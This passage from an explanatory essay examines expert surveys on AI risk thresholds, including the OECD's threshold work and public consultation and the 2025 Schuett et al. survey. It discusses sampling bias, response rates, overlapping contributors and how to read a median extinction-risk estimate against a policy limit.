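The UN has since set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In July 2026, UN News (2026) reported the panel's estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, added that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". People can check the estimate by counting machines, but to assess Ressa's statement they would need to know how likely she thinks the harm is and how much risk she would accept.

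### Asking experts where to draw the line

In 2024, the OECD took up the question of acceptable risk from AI. A threshold is a point that a government or company sets in advance and above which it requires extra precautions. For example, a law could require additional safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* reports that 27 countries and the EU had agreed to aim to identify such thresholds for the most advanced AI, so a survey on the subject already had likely users.

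*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how far 166 experts agreed with 98 statements. The survey ran from August to October 2024. Jonas Schuett had also helped to run the 2020 survey on risk scenarios that Omaar cited to the US Senate, and one of his co-authors on the 2025 paper was Karine Perset of the OECD. The OECD says in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that it "conducted" both the expert survey and a parallel public consultation.

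The OECD used its *AI Futures* page to ask the public how appropriate they thought thresholds based on computing power were. The answers could go almost directly into a policy paper, which makes them more useful for drafting laws than the AI Impacts surveys. An official deciding whether computing power is a suitable trigger for safety tests learns almost nothing from a median estimate of extinction risk.

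A question about what governments should do mixes facts with values, and an expert on neural networks has no special authority over values. Two experts can agree exactly on how dangerous a model is but disagree about a threshold because one cares more about the benefits of releasing it. Agreement among experts on what governments should do is therefore weaker evidence than agreement on what a machine can do, and it does not show that a measure would work.

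People also agree more easily on principles than on numbers. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally agreed, for example, that several parties should have a say in setting thresholds. This is useful advice about procedure, but a government could follow it and still not know where to set the thresholds. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

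With 98 statements, the choice of which result to quote matters even more than in the AI Impacts surveys, which have four questions on extinction and similar outcomes. Supporters of strict rules will find statements that suit them, and their opponents may too. A minister's speech has room for only one or two, so anyone checking it should also read the neighbouring statements, especially those that express nearly the same idea in different words.

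The sample also needs checking, because organisers who want people with relevant knowledge usually draw up a list of invitees, and the results can depend on who is on it. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), an earlier survey of the same type, invited 92 leading experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to say how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies developing AGI should do. Fifty-one of the experts responded, a rate of 55%, far above the 15% that AI Impacts achieved in 2023. But a high response rate shows only that the answers represent the people invited. A different 92 people might have answered differently, even if all of them had replied.

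The 166 responses to the thresholds survey raise the same issue, because the number alone doesn't show who was invited or how many declined. People who consider thresholds pointless may also be less likely to complete a survey with 98 statements about them. The OECD's public consultation could correct some of this, since it was open to all interested parties, and *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* announced that the deadline had been extended from 10 September to 1 October. But an open consultation attracts people with strong opinions or something to gain, so adding it to an expert survey brings in new arguments without making either group representative.

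Some people also contributed to more than one of these sources. Stuart Russell testified to the US Senate and was a senior adviser for every edition of the international report. He was also one of the three co-chairs of the OECD's expert group on AI futures, and the OECD launched the consultation on the co-chairs' behalf. Support for an idea in all three places may therefore come partly from the same person.

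An organisation that writes its own survey questions does not have to ask about values. In a 2016 pilot study, the OECD showed computer scientists questions from its test of adults' skills and asked whether AI could already answer them and whether it would be able to in five years. This method suits the OECD, which compares workers' skills across countries, and the forecast could be checked by 2021. However, the OECD wanted a method that would ideally reflect a consensus of experts, and a single agreed answer can hide disagreement, as a median can.

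A government that wants to set a limit on risk needs both kinds of survey. Suppose it tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome within 100 years, which is about 5 in 10,000 per year if the risk is spread evenly, or five times the limit. But the 5% covers all future AI from every developer, while a regulator has to decide about one model at a time, and no survey of AI researchers has yet shown how to divide the risk among models.
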